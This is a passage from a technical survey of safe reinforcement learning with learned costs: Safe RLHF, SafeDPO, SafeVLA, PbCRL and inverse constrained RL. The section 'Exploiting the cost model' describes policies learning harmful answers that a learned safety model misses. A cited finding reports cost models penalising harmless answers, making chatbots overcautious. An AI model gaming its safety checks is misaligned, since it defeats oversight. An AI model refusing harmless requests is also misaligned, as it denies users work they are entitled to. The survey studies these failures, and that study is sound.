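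Like any limit on average cost, a budget of −3 allows some severe cases. For example, nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 meet it exactly. Negative costs make this worse. If a refusal becomes more emphatic and its cost falls from −4 to −8, nobody is safer, but the costs of other answers can now rise by a total of 4 within the same budget. The scale also doesn't ensure that a catastrophic answer's cost is proportional to its consequences. Cost models for robots have the same problem when rare costs are very large.

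*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that keep a learned cost but change the constraint. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, while RAD constrains the distribution of costs and not only its average. RAD's constraint addresses the problem of severe answers more directly, since a rare answer with a high cost can violate it even when the average is low. Both methods still miss answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

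### Exploiting the cost model

The test accuracy of 86% was measured on answers written before the next round of fine-tuning. That round then trains the model to give answers with a high reward and a low estimated cost, so harmful answers that the cost model misses can become more common, like the car's cutting in ahead of a lorry. The refusal that recommended murder weapons would make sense if refusing lowered the estimated cost and giving details raised the reward, but Dai and colleagues do not report that answer's scores. They describe such answers as an intermediate stage in learning to be both helpful and harmless.

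*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) provides more direct evidence of errors. It found that Safe RLHF's cost model often reacts to sensitive words and assigns inflated costs to harmless answers, which would make a chatbot too cautious. An expert also judged 56 of the 898 answers that the paper's own cost model had classified as safe to be unsafe. These tests establish errors on finished answers but do not show a policy learning to exploit them.

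Safe RLHF has some protection against over-optimisation. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far training can change it, and in each new round annotators label the current model's answers, including its responses to attacks. Once the average cost is within the budget, λ falls, which weakens the incentive to lower the estimated cost further. Girgis and colleagues cite earlier work that used this property to counter over-optimisation by setting a threshold for each component of a reward instead of maximising it without limit. However, a lower λ does not prevent harm that the cost model misses, because that harm still earns reward.

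The best check is an evaluation that does not use the cost model, and the annotators' figure of 2.45%, which comes from such an evaluation, supports Safe RLHF. The later *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) is harder to interpret. It starts from the same Alpaca-7B and uses the released Beaver cost model for both training and evaluation. This treats the learned estimate as ground truth, so a policy that exploited its errors would appear safe.

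### SafeDPO: labels without a cost model

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a language model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, avoids the reward model. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π_ref, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt

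The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so the unknown constant cancels and a program can fit the language model directly to people's comparisons. This is possible because the comparisons do not set a zero point, although the lack of one is an obstacle for budgets.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, extend the idea to safety by returning to the original requirement that no answer be unsafe. The best policy under this requirement gives unsafe answers a probability of zero, as if their reward were minus infinity, so any safe answer should be preferred to any unsafe one. Each record in the data has a prompt, two answers ranked by preference and a safety label for each answer. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, SafeDPO swaps the two answers in the ranking if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. The refusal to help a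 would-be serial killer is then preferred, although the other answer was more helpful. Pairs of safe answers keep their order.

SafeDPO also requires the safe answer in a mixed pair to win by a margin Δ. Suppose the safe answer's implied reward is already higher by 2. Without a margin, the loss is only 0.13, so training does little to widen the difference. With a margin of 5, the loss is 3.05, and training keeps widening it. *BSO* points out that this margin is a heuristic and does not follow from the original objective.

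SafeDPO thus drops the cost model, the multiplier and the budget. The policy has no learned cost to exploit, but mistakes in the labels affect it directly. If an annotator overlooks the harm in the more helpful answer, the pair keeps its order and training favours the harmful answer. SafeDPO also forbids all unsafe answers equally, so a developer cannot tolerate small harms while ruling out large ones. Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety and acknowledge that the trade-off is conservativeness.

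### Other work from 2025 and 2026

Like Safe RLHF, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps a budget for an unknown cost and learns about that cost from comparisons, but it trains two models instead of three. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also learns its cost, but replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates an answer. Constrained GRPO uses written costs rather than learned ones.

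*Suan* (September 2026) aims to correct weaknesses in methods that use DPO with safety labels.

For models that handle images as well as text, *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) again learns the cost from human feedback and treats training as a min-max problem over the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. The paper reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

Helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict less than Safe RLHF assumes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reports that a language model trained with PPO only for helpfulness, without any cost, was judged more harmless than the starting model in 60.7% of comparisons. The figure was 76.5% for Safe RLHF and 82.1% for the paper's own learned cost. A cost model therefore helped, but some of the improvement came from the reward.

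### SafeVLA: written costs for robots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from camera images and spoken or written instructions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) used a Lagrangian method to fine-tune a VLA to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. Several of the researchers had also worked on Safe RLHF, but the team wrote the costs for SafeVLA by hand.

Each cost comes from a logical test on the simulator's data. Some tests look at a single step, for example to check whether the robot has touched dangerous equipment such as an active stovetop. Others look at several steps. The test for blind spots checks whether the robot hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see, and another checks whether its actions make a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table. Each violation has a cost of 1. If a violation involves several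 steps, the whole cost is assigned to the last one, even though an earlier movement may have caused the accident. Zhang and colleagues leave a better division of the cost to future work.

Compared with FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tuned for task success without a safety constraint, total cost fell by 83.58% across three tasks:

| Task | SafeVLA success | SafeVLA cost | FLaRe success | FLaRe cost |
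| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find an object | 86.5% | 1.854 | 82.2% | 12.356 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8% | 0.372 | 91.2% | 7.076 |
| Find and pick up an object | 63.7% | 8.084 | 60.5% | 43.364 |

Written costs work here because the simulator tracks where every object is and whether it has moved. Training can use 150,000 generated indoor scenes without anyone labelling them. A robot in a real kitchen has only its sensors, so it could use the trained policy but could not easily compute the same costs for further training.

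Two recent papers try to obtain costs from images instead. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned video model to predict the future safety costs of a robot's actions. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score safety according to a written rubric, which removes the need for manual cost labels. It reports 57% less cumulative cost than SafeVLA on average over five benchmarks, and a success rate 0.13 higher. The vision-language model replaces the evaluator, but it too may consistently miss a hazard.

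## Comparisons that miss rare large costs: preference-based constraint inference

Safe RLHF uses safety labels to set the zero point of its cost scale. But whether the average cost stays below zero also depends on how far each score is from zero, which yes-or-no labels don't show. Li, Ruan and Geng argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that cost models trained this way tend to underestimate danger. They propose a correction called Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL).

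### A perfect ranking with the wrong average

Suppose a robot makes ten runs under a budget of 20. Nine runs cost 10 each and the tenth costs 200, so the average cost is 29 and the policy breaks the budget. An evaluator labels the nine runs safe and the tenth unsafe, and judges the tenth worse than any of the others. A cost model that scores the nine runs at −1 and the tenth at 2 fits all these judgements. But its average score is −0.7, so the policy appears within budget. The tenth run would need a score above 9 to make the average positive.

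If the tenth run had cost 21 instead of 200, the evaluator would have given the same labels, but the average would have been 11.1, well within the budget. No method can distinguish these two cases using only the ten labels and the ranking. Disagreement among people could hint at the size of a difference, but a script that always picks the lower-cost run gives the same answer whether the difference is 1 or 190.

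Li and colleagues expect very high-cost runs to be common in safety problems because one accident often leads to more. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is still close to it and may hit it again. The costs of its runs therefore have a heavy right tail, with most low and a few very high. They argue that the Bradley–Terry model tends to learn a roughly symmetric distribution of costs, whose average is too low.

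This does not have to happen. The cost model adds up scores for single steps, so in a run of 1,000 steps it could score each step at its true cost minus 0.02. The total would then be the run's true cost minus 20, which fits every label and gives the right average. Many wrong solutions also fit the labels, so experiments are needed to show which kind a neural network finds. Li and colleagues scored 5,000 runs of a robot driving to a goal among obstacles. The plain Bradley–Terry model put the average cost below the budget, when the true average was above it.

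### Pushing unsafe runs further above zero

PbCRL keeps the usual pairwise loss, which trains the model to rank runs correctly, and changes the loss for the safety labels. With Ĉ(τ) as a run's total learned cost, the two cases are

safe run: −log σ(−Ĉ(τ))

unsafe run: −log σ(Ĉ(τ) − δ)

Setting δ to zero gives the ordinary loss. With a positive δ, a score slightly above zero is no longer enough for an unsafe run. Li and colleagues call the region up to δ the dead zone. At a score of 2, the slope of the ordinary loss has a magnitude of only about 0.12, so training barely raises the score further. With δ = 1, the magnitude is about 0.27.

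They prove that an unsafe run's score is always higher with the dead zone than without it, given the same starting score and learning rate. High costs are therefore more probable under the learned distribution, which they describe as a heavier tail. But adding the same constant to every unsafe score would also satisfy this condition, and the safety loss pushes up the score of a run that cost 21 exactly as hard as that of one that cost 200. The proof also treats each score as a separate number, leaving out the pairwise loss and the network that links the scores of similar runs. It establishes that the learned costs go up, but not whether they get closer to the true ones.

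In the ten-run example, raising the tenth score from 2 to 3 only moves the average from −0.7 to −0.6. The score would have to rise by more than 7 to make the average positive. The right value of δ depends on how rare the accidents are and how large their costs are, but only their rarity can be estimated from the labels.

A dead zone can also do harm when costs have no heavy tail. The delivery robot's routes cost 40 and 10, which are equally far from its budget of 25. Scores of 1 and −1 therefore lead to the correct policy, which takes each route half the time. If the dead zone raises the fast route's score to 2, the robot can take it only a third of the time. It then earns 7.33 instead of 8, at a true cost of 20.

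### Spreading the costs and recalibrating δ

The third part of the loss rewards the model for giving different runs different costs:

−ζ Var(Ĉ) / H

Var(Ĉ) is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, H is the entropy of the preference labels (how unpredictable they are), and ζ is a small weight. If the order within each pair is random, about half the labels favour the first run, so H hardly changes and the term just rewards variance.

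A policy needs these differences to improve, because if every run has the same estimated cost, no action appears to have a lower cost than another. Li and colleagues show that the variance of the learned costs limits how large the policy's cost gradient can be. More variance raises that limit without guaranteeing a larger gradient, and multiplying every cost by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding any information. Still, the variance term helped on the goal-reaching task, where removing it lowered the reward from 23.4 to 20.7 and left the final cost almost unchanged, at 18.4 instead of 18.5. With a weight ten times larger than the chosen one, the reward fell to 6.5.

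To reduce the number of labels needed during policy training, PbCRL first trains the cost model on stored runs with a fixed δ. PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy with the learned cost and a budget of zero. At intervals, the evaluator labels a small batch of new runs, and the program retrains the cost model and adjusts δ to bring the share of runs that score above zero closer to the share that the evaluator labelled unsafe.

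This adjustment can miss the error that PbCRL is supposed to correct. In the ten-run example, the model correctly classifies one run in ten as unsafe, so δ doesn't change even though the average has the wrong sign.

The new labels still helped, lowering the policy's cost from 22.70 to 18.50 on the goal task (budget 20) and from 37.48 to 34.86 on a box-pushing task (budget 35). Since the labels also retrain the cost model on the policy's current behaviour, this comparison doesn't show how much the change in δ contributed.

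Li and colleagues also prove that PbCRL converges to a locally optimal policy if the cost model learns much faster than the policy and the policy learns much faster than the Lagrange multiplier. The proof applies to the learned constraint, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy satisfies the true one.

### Results on six simulated tasks

The experiments used three walking robots with speed limits and three Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a simple robot moves among obstacles. A script produced all the labels from the simulator's true cost and budget. The stored runs came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, presumably trained on the true cost, since no learned cost existed at that stage. A developer without a cost function would have to get the first runs some other way, and those runs might be much less informative about behaviour near the budget. Each method had 20,000 queries. The table gives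 reward / true cost, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Budget | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 / 4.82 | 2,367 / 4.66 | 2,494 / 5.58 | 2,084 / 3.26 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 / 4.88 | 2,659 / 4.62 | 2,807 / 4.91 | 2,415 / 3.66 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 / 5.03 | 5,247 / 4.85 | 5,948 / 5.89 | 4,816 / 4.05 |
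| Goal | 20 | 23.50 / 20.70 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 24.26 / 26.97 | 5.78 / 8.20 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 1.07 / 20.05 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 / 38.25 | 8.73 / 37.51 | 9.01 / 50.78 | −2.01 / 4.26 |

PbCRL's average cost was within the budget on all six tasks, while the plain Bradley–Terry model exceeded it on five. The plain model went over by 20% to 35% on the obstacle tasks and by at most 18% on the speed-limit tasks, which fits the idea that collisions lead to further collisions. On Walker2d, the plain model met the budget and earned more reward than PbCRL. PbCRL also gave up a third of the reward on Push, where its average cost was so close to the budget that some of the five training runs probably exceeded it.

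The learned costs support the diagnosis more directly. On Goal, the plain model estimated the final policy's average cost at 0.12, close to its budget of zero, but the true average was 26.97. On Button, it classified runs slightly more accurately than PbCRL (82% against 80%), yet its policy had a cost of 50.78, compared with 37.51 for PbCRL's. Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy will stay within budget. Part of the gap may come from training, though, because a policy drifts towards costs that its model misses, whatever the shape of the cost distribution.

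Li and colleagues also measured how far each learned cost distribution was from the true one. They used the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution's values must move to reproduce the other. On Goal, the distance was 16.8 for PbCRL, 42.7 for the plain model and 68.1 for RLSF, and the three methods ranked in the same order on Push and Button.

On Goal, enlarging the dead zone reduced the policy's cost from 28.05 at δ = 0 to 27.46 at 0.1, 18.50 at 1 and 16.49 at 2, while the reward fell only from 24.55 to 22.51. The distance from the true distribution was smallest at δ = 1, but measuring that distance requires the true costs. Classification accuracy was 87% at δ = 1 and 88% at δ = 2, so a developer who had only labels would have had no reason to prefer δ = 1.

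A simpler remedy is to keep the plain model and lower its budget. Li and colleagues tried budgets of 18, 15 and 10 on Goal, and report that this reduced the true cost but balanced reward and cost less well than PbCRL did. They add that a developer who has only labels doesn't know the true budget, so can't lower it. The developer can partly get around this by requiring the average learned cost to be somewhat below zero, as Safe RLHF did with its budget of −3.

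### Why RLSF did so badly

RLSF's reward of 5.78 on Goal in the 2026 comparison is surprisingly low, since Chirra and colleagues reported 24.65 for the same method. They used a budget of 40 instead of 20, but the difference in labels probably matters more. They had a label for every step, while the 2026 comparison apparently used only labels for whole runs. Whole-run labels make RLSF overestimate costs on this task.

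The learned costs show the same problem. RLSF estimated a cost of 89.52 for a Goal policy whose true cost was 8.20. It was the only method given the true budget of 20, but its estimates were so far above that budget that the multiplier would likely have kept rising.

The labels may also have broken RLSF's rule that a safe run has no unsafe steps, as they did in the comparison with TraCeS. In PbCRL's data, a run is safe if its total cost is within the budget, so a safe run on Goal can have 20 collisions. The comparison shows that RLSF is a bad choice when only labels on whole runs are available. It doesn't show that PbCRL would beat RLSF if RLSF had the labels it was designed to use on such tasks.

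### Driving and a small language model

In two simulated motorway tasks with a budget of 0.1, PbCRL had an average cost of 0.07 when the road ahead was blocked and 0.08 when changing lanes. Its rewards were 36.4 and 51.4, close to those of PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost. Li and colleagues report that the plain Bradley–Terry model exceeded the budget in both tasks and that RLSF was too cautious.

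The heavier tail probably doesn't explain this result, because the distance between the learned and true cost distributions on the blocked road was nearly the same for PbCRL (5.9) and the plain model (6.0). Either small differences near the budget matter more than this distance suggests, or another part of PbCRL, such as the variance term, made the policy safer.

In a language test they call preliminary, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the Safe RLHF data and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the answers. PbCRL won 80.7% of comparisons for helpfulness and Safe RLHF 79.4%, a much smaller difference than for harmlessness. The average learned costs were almost equal, at −3.03 and −2.97. The results have no error bars. The original reason to expect a heavy tail also applies less clearly to this test, because a single answer has no chain of collisions.

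### What a label on one run can mean

PbCRL's script labels a run unsafe if that run's cost is above the budget, but the constraint limits the average cost over runs. The delivery robot's best policy takes the fast route half the time, although every fast-route run would be labelled unsafe. A person who calls a run unsafe may well mean that it should never happen. The natural constraint would then be a limit on the share of unsafe runs, which can be computed directly from the labels without estimating the size of the costs. The budget in TraCeS works roughly like this. The weakness of such a limit is that a run with a cost of 21 counts the same as one with a cost of 200.

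Limiting the average cost requires information from the evaluator about how large the costs are. The evaluator could say whether one bad crash is worse than ten scrapes, or rate severity, though people use rating scales inconsistently.

People also mislabel preferences, but PbCRL assumes that every label is correct. Li and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by corrupting some preference labels at random. On Goal, PbCRL's distance from the true cost distribution rose from 16.8 to 24.5 with 5% noise, 36.8 with 10% and 82.8 with 30%. The plain model did worse up to 10% but slightly better at 30%, with a distance of 79.6. The test doesn't cover an evaluator who always overlooks the same hazard.

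Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, used both synthetic feedback and feedback from real people. Their method, PreSa, learns from recorded data without further interaction. They report that it consistently found safe policies with high rewards on continuous control tasks and outperformed offline methods given the true reward and cost.

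## Costs inferred from what experts avoid: inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Labels and comparisons both need an evaluator to judge behaviour. Sometimes records already exist of people doing the job safely, such as the routes of experienced drivers or the decisions of power grid operators. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover the cost function from such demonstrations. It takes the reward as given, looks for behaviour with higher reward that the experts avoided, and assumes that a constraint ruled it out.

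### Ten trips around a park

Suppose a courier can cross a park for a reward of −2 or go around it for a reward of −4. In ten recorded trips, the courier always went around. A single trip would be weak evidence, because it could be a mistake. To judge how strong the evidence from ten trips is, we need a model of how often an expert picks the lower-reward option.

Most of this research uses the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward:

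P(τ) = e^(r(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(r(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without any constraint, the courier goes around with probability e^(−4) / (e^(−2) + e^(−4)), or 12%. The probability of ten such trips in a row is about 6 in 10 billion. If a rule forbids crossing the park, going around is the only option, so the probability of ten such trips is 1. After seeing them, someone who had put the chance of such a rule at one in a million should be more than 99.9% sure of it.

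This conclusion depends on the reward being correct. Suppose the courier likes the view, so the longer route is really worth 0 instead of −4. An unconstrained courier would then choose it 88% of the time, and would choose it ten times in a row with probability 28%. A program that still uses −4 will infer a rule to explain those ten trips, even though none is needed.

The calculation also treats the ten trips as independent choices. A courier who picked the longer route on the first day and never reconsidered it has made only one choice, with a probability of 12%. The method therefore needs experts who are close to optimal, because otherwise it infers constraints from their habits.

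### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry (2019) built a general algorithm on this idea in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from a nominal problem, which has the states, actions, transitions and reward but not the unknown constraints. This problem can be generic, such as a car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h, and the algorithm then adds the limits of a particular car and road. The nominal problem can also describe a familiar place before something in it changed.

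For N demonstrations and a set C of forbidden states and actions, the likelihood is

P(demonstrations | C) = Π e^(r(τ)) / Z(C)^N

where the product runs over the demonstrations and Z(C) counts only the trajectories that avoid C. If any demonstration enters C, the likelihood is zero. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the best C makes Z(C) as small as possible without ruling out a demonstration. In other words, it forbids what an unconstrained expert would most probably have done.

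The likelihood would be highest if C contained everything the experts never did, but such a constraint would be useless for any new task. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding a single state, action or feature at a time and stopping early. Each round has four steps:

1. For every candidate, the algorithm computes the probability that an expert who respects the constraints found so far would encounter it at least once in a run.
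2. It discards the candidates that occur in a demonstration.
3. It selects the remaining candidate with the highest probability.
4. It checks how much closer the predicted behaviour would come to the demonstrations, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the improvement is below a threshold, it stops without adding the candidate.

The likelihood itself would be a poor stopping rule, because it depends on the number of demonstrations even if each one is equally probable.

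Suppose the courier has a third route, through an industrial estate, with a reward of −9. With no constraints, the divergence is 2.13. Forbidding the park lowers it to 0.007, so the algorithm adds that constraint. The third route's low reward already explains why the courier never took it, so forbidding the industrial estate as well could lower the divergence by only another 0.007. This is below the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, so the algorithm stops.

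Choosing the best combination of constraints is computationally hard, but the one-at-a-time method is guaranteed to find constraints that rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

Scobee and Sastry first tried the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found constraints on states, actions and features, but missed some of the true ones, such as a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that would not help an agent reach the bottom-right corner. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the demonstrations closely but added many false constraints.

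They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so nobody had to write it by hand. The algorithm found the obstacle in the centre, though not every part of it, and wrongly marked three other places as forbidden.

This method cannot infer a constraint that the demonstrations violate even once. If the courier crosses the park once in a thousand trips, the likelihood of a ban is zero and the algorithm cannot add it. The algorithm also needs a finite list of states and known transitions. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) divides a continuous system into a table of states so that the same algorithm applies, and tests this on a pendulum with a two-dimensional state. Such tables quickly become too large for systems with many dimensions.

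### A neural network instead of a list

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network ζ(s,a), whose output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The cost model is ĉ = 1 − ζ. As in RLSF, multiplying the network's outputs for single steps gives the value for a whole trajectory.

With this change, the gradient of the log-likelihood becomes a difference between two averages:

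E_expert[ Σ_t ∇ log ζ(s_t, a_t) ] − E_learner[ Σ_t ∇ log ζ(s_t, a_t) ]

The learner is a policy that maximises reward under the current ζ. The first term raises ζ where the experts go, and the second lowers it where the learner goes. Suppose the experts spend an average of 5 steps per run in some region. If the learner also spends 5 steps there, the terms cancel, but if it spends 20, ζ falls there and the next policy will spend less time in the region. Once the learner behaves like the experts, the terms cancel everywhere and ζ stops changing.

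Training alternates between the policy and the network. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier trains the learner under the current constraint, with a bonus for randomness to match the maximum-entropy model. The limit on the expected cost is slightly above zero because the network's output never quite reaches 1, so a limit of exactly zero would rule out every policy. The learner then generates trajectories, and the program updates ζ.

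Training the policy is slow, so Anwar and colleagues use the same learner trajectories for several updates of ζ. After the first update, these trajectories come from an outdated policy. The program corrects for this with importance sampling, weighting each step by ζ_new / ζ_old. If an update lowers ζ for a step from 0.8 to 0.4, the step counts half as much, because a policy trained with the new ζ would take it less often. The weights are reliable only for small changes, so the program stops updating ζ when the estimated divergence between the old and new policies exceeds a limit. In tests on a simulated robot, both the weights and the early stop were important.

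A regulariser replaces Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule. It subtracts δ|1 − ζ(τ)| from the objective for each expert and learner trajectory, where δ is a constant below 1. This penalises the network for forbidding a trajectory, so it should forbid one only if that makes the demonstrations more likely.

Even with these savings, every round involves constrained reinforcement learning, which a developer with a known cost function has to do only once. The learner also has to behave unsafely, because at the start it hasn't learned what to avoid. It takes the forbidden route, and the network learns from the contrast with the experts. Anwar and colleagues assume a simulator in which such violations do no harm. They acknowledge that one can be difficult to build for an industrial plant, and suggest learning from logged data alone as future work. In *Provably Efficient Exploration In Inverse Constrained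 Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) say the efficiency of current sampling methods is also unclear, and propose an exploration strategy with a guarantee.

### Transfer between robots

In the first of the 2021 experiments, an agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile. Without constraints, it drove back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert. The other two experiments used simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which earned reward for covering distance. Both could move backwards more easily than forwards, but a constraint forbade going more than 3 units behind the origin.

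Anwar and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. One trained an ordinary classifier to tell expert trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent and used it as the constraint. The other, based on the imitation method GAIL, added log ζ to the reward as a penalty and used no budget. Their method and the penalty method both reached the expert's performance, while the classifier did much worse.

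The methods differed more when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned with Ant to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point robot with a different reward. Only agents using the new method's constraint performed as well as an expert. The other two methods' constraints evidently forbade far too much, since agents using them never broke the rule but earned less reward than an agent that ignored it, even though each violation ended that agent's episode.

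Anwar and colleagues retrained the constraint for the point robot using only Ant's position, since the two robots have little else in common. This limits the network's input to the variables that matter, and a developer who knew which variables mattered to a real constraint might be able to write it down.

### A benchmark built from known constraints

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested these methods more widely in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers follow, so constraints inferred from their data couldn't be checked against the true ones. The benchmark therefore uses demonstrations from artificial experts, PPO-Lagrangian agents trained with a hand-written cost, and excludes trajectories that break the constraint.

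In five tasks, simulated robots must not go beyond a certain position. Two driving tasks recreate traffic from recordings of German motorways, divided into 3,041 scenarios. In one, the car must stay below 40 metres per second, and in the other, it must keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

The benchmark includes the three methods from the 2021 paper and a new one, VICRL. For each state and action, VICRL learns a probability distribution, instead of a single number, for how permissible the action is. It draws constraints from this distribution and requires the agent to satisfy them, which makes the agent more careful where the demonstrations don't make clear what is allowed. The table shows the percentage of test runs that broke the true constraint.

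| Task | Penalty in the reward | Classifier | 2021 method | VICRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

These violation rates are high for constraints that a programmer could write in one line. The penalty method had the lowest rates on the motorway, but its cars often left the road. Its average reward on the speed task was −19.3, while the other three methods scored between −0.9 and 1.0. VICRL did best overall, though no method was consistently ahead. When the car had to learn the speed and distance limits together, the violation rates stayed about the same but the reward fell significantly.

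The motorway limits are also lenient. Cars in the recordings typically travel at about 30 metres per second, so a 20-metre gap lasts two thirds of a second, while the usual advice is two seconds. Liu and colleagues tried requiring 40 or 60 metres, but even agents that knew the constraint drove badly and frequently left the road to keep their distance. Their survey notes that a fixed gap also ignores traffic and weather, which affect the safe distance.

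In a seven-by-seven grid world, where the whole constraint can be shown on a map, most methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's. But the learned constraints were usually larger than the true ones, despite the regularisers. A learner can therefore copy the expert well with the wrong constraint, and the error may only appear when the task changes.

The benchmark also simulates imperfect experts by adding random actions to HalfCheetah's demonstrations so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contain a violation. Violation rates rose and rewards fell for every method. The 2021 method held up best, although it also became much worse at 80%. It is more robust than Scobee and Sastry's algorithm because a few expert visits to a forbidden region weaken the evidence for the constraint without ruling it out.

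More demonstrations also help distinguish a real constraint from a gap in the data. The survey describes a confidence-aware method from 2024 that is designed to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one, with a confidence level the developer chooses, such as 95%. If the resulting policy performs too poorly, the developer can collect more demonstrations, which reduce the uncertainty and allow a looser constraint.

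### Bad luck in the demonstrations

The maximum-entropy formula assumes that the expert chooses the whole trajectory, which is true only if actions have predictable results. On an icy path, the courier may slip onto a flower bed without choosing to. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their formula is exact only when there is no such randomness, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge the same about theirs.

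According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, later methods replace the entropy of whole trajectories with causal entropy, which models each action separately, using only what the expert could know at the time. One of these methods also redefines a forbidden action as one that leads to a forbidden state with a probability above some threshold. A step beside the flower bed might then be acceptable with a 1% risk of slipping but not with a 30% risk.

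When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the robots' movements in the benchmark, it generally did little harm to the methods' performance until the noise level reached about 0.1. Some noise even reduced violations for the classifier and the 2021 method, because it led them to learn stricter constraints.

### Experts with a budget

So far the constraints have been hard, so an expert's visit to a place is evidence that the place is allowed. That inference fails when experts have a budget. The best policy for the delivery robot takes the fast route half the time, so the demonstrations include both routes, and a method that only looks for avoided places would find nothing to forbid.

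*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case with a method that alternates between two problems. The first is to find the highest-reward policy whose expected cost is within the budget. The second is to find a cost function that gives the learner's past policies the highest possible cost while keeping the experts' average cost within the budget.

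The delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for the fast route and 6 for the slow one, so the first policy always takes the fast route. The method then finds the highest cost for the fast route that keeps the experts' average cost within the budget of 25. Since the experts use each route half the time and costs cannot be negative, that cost is 50, with 0 for the slow route. Under these costs, the next policy can take the fast route at most half the time without exceeding the budget, so it matches the experts.

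The true costs are 40 and 10, so the learned costs are wrong although the policy is right. If the developer raised the budget to 30, the true costs would allow the fast route two thirds of the time, but the learned costs would allow it only three fifths.

The method also assumes that the experts use their whole budget. Suppose they are more cautious than necessary and take the fast route only a quarter of the time. The learned cost of the fast route then rises to 100, and the robot also takes it a quarter of the time. It earns 7 instead of 8, because the demonstrations would look the same whether the experts' limit was strict or they left some of it unused.

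### Doing without the multiplier

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, question whether constraint inference needs a special method at all. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, has two nested parts: a search for the reward and the training of a policy. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning has three, because it also adjusts the Lagrange multiplier:

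max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

Here π_E is the expert's policy, and J(π, f) is the expected total of f under the policy π. The multiplier and the cost appear only as the product λc, so a cost of 50 with a multiplier of 0.08 has the same effect as a cost of 4 with a multiplier of 1. If the network can represent every positive multiple of a cost function, the search over c already covers all these products, and λ is unnecessary. Without λ, the problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning of a correction to a known reward.

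When the cost is given, λ is needed because the cost's scale is fixed. A learned cost has no fixed scale, so the argument seems sound. It does not apply directly to the 2021 method, whose network can only output costs between 0 and 1. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use an output with no upper limit and penalise large costs on the experts' trajectories, where the cost should be zero. They also suggest using separate critics for reward and cost, since only the cost changes during training, and periodically resetting the policy network's last layer so it can keep adapting.

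They report that the approach performed as well as or better than earlier methods on the benchmark's simulated robots. The earlier penalty method also used no multiplier but had mixed results, so its weaknesses may have come from how it was implemented.

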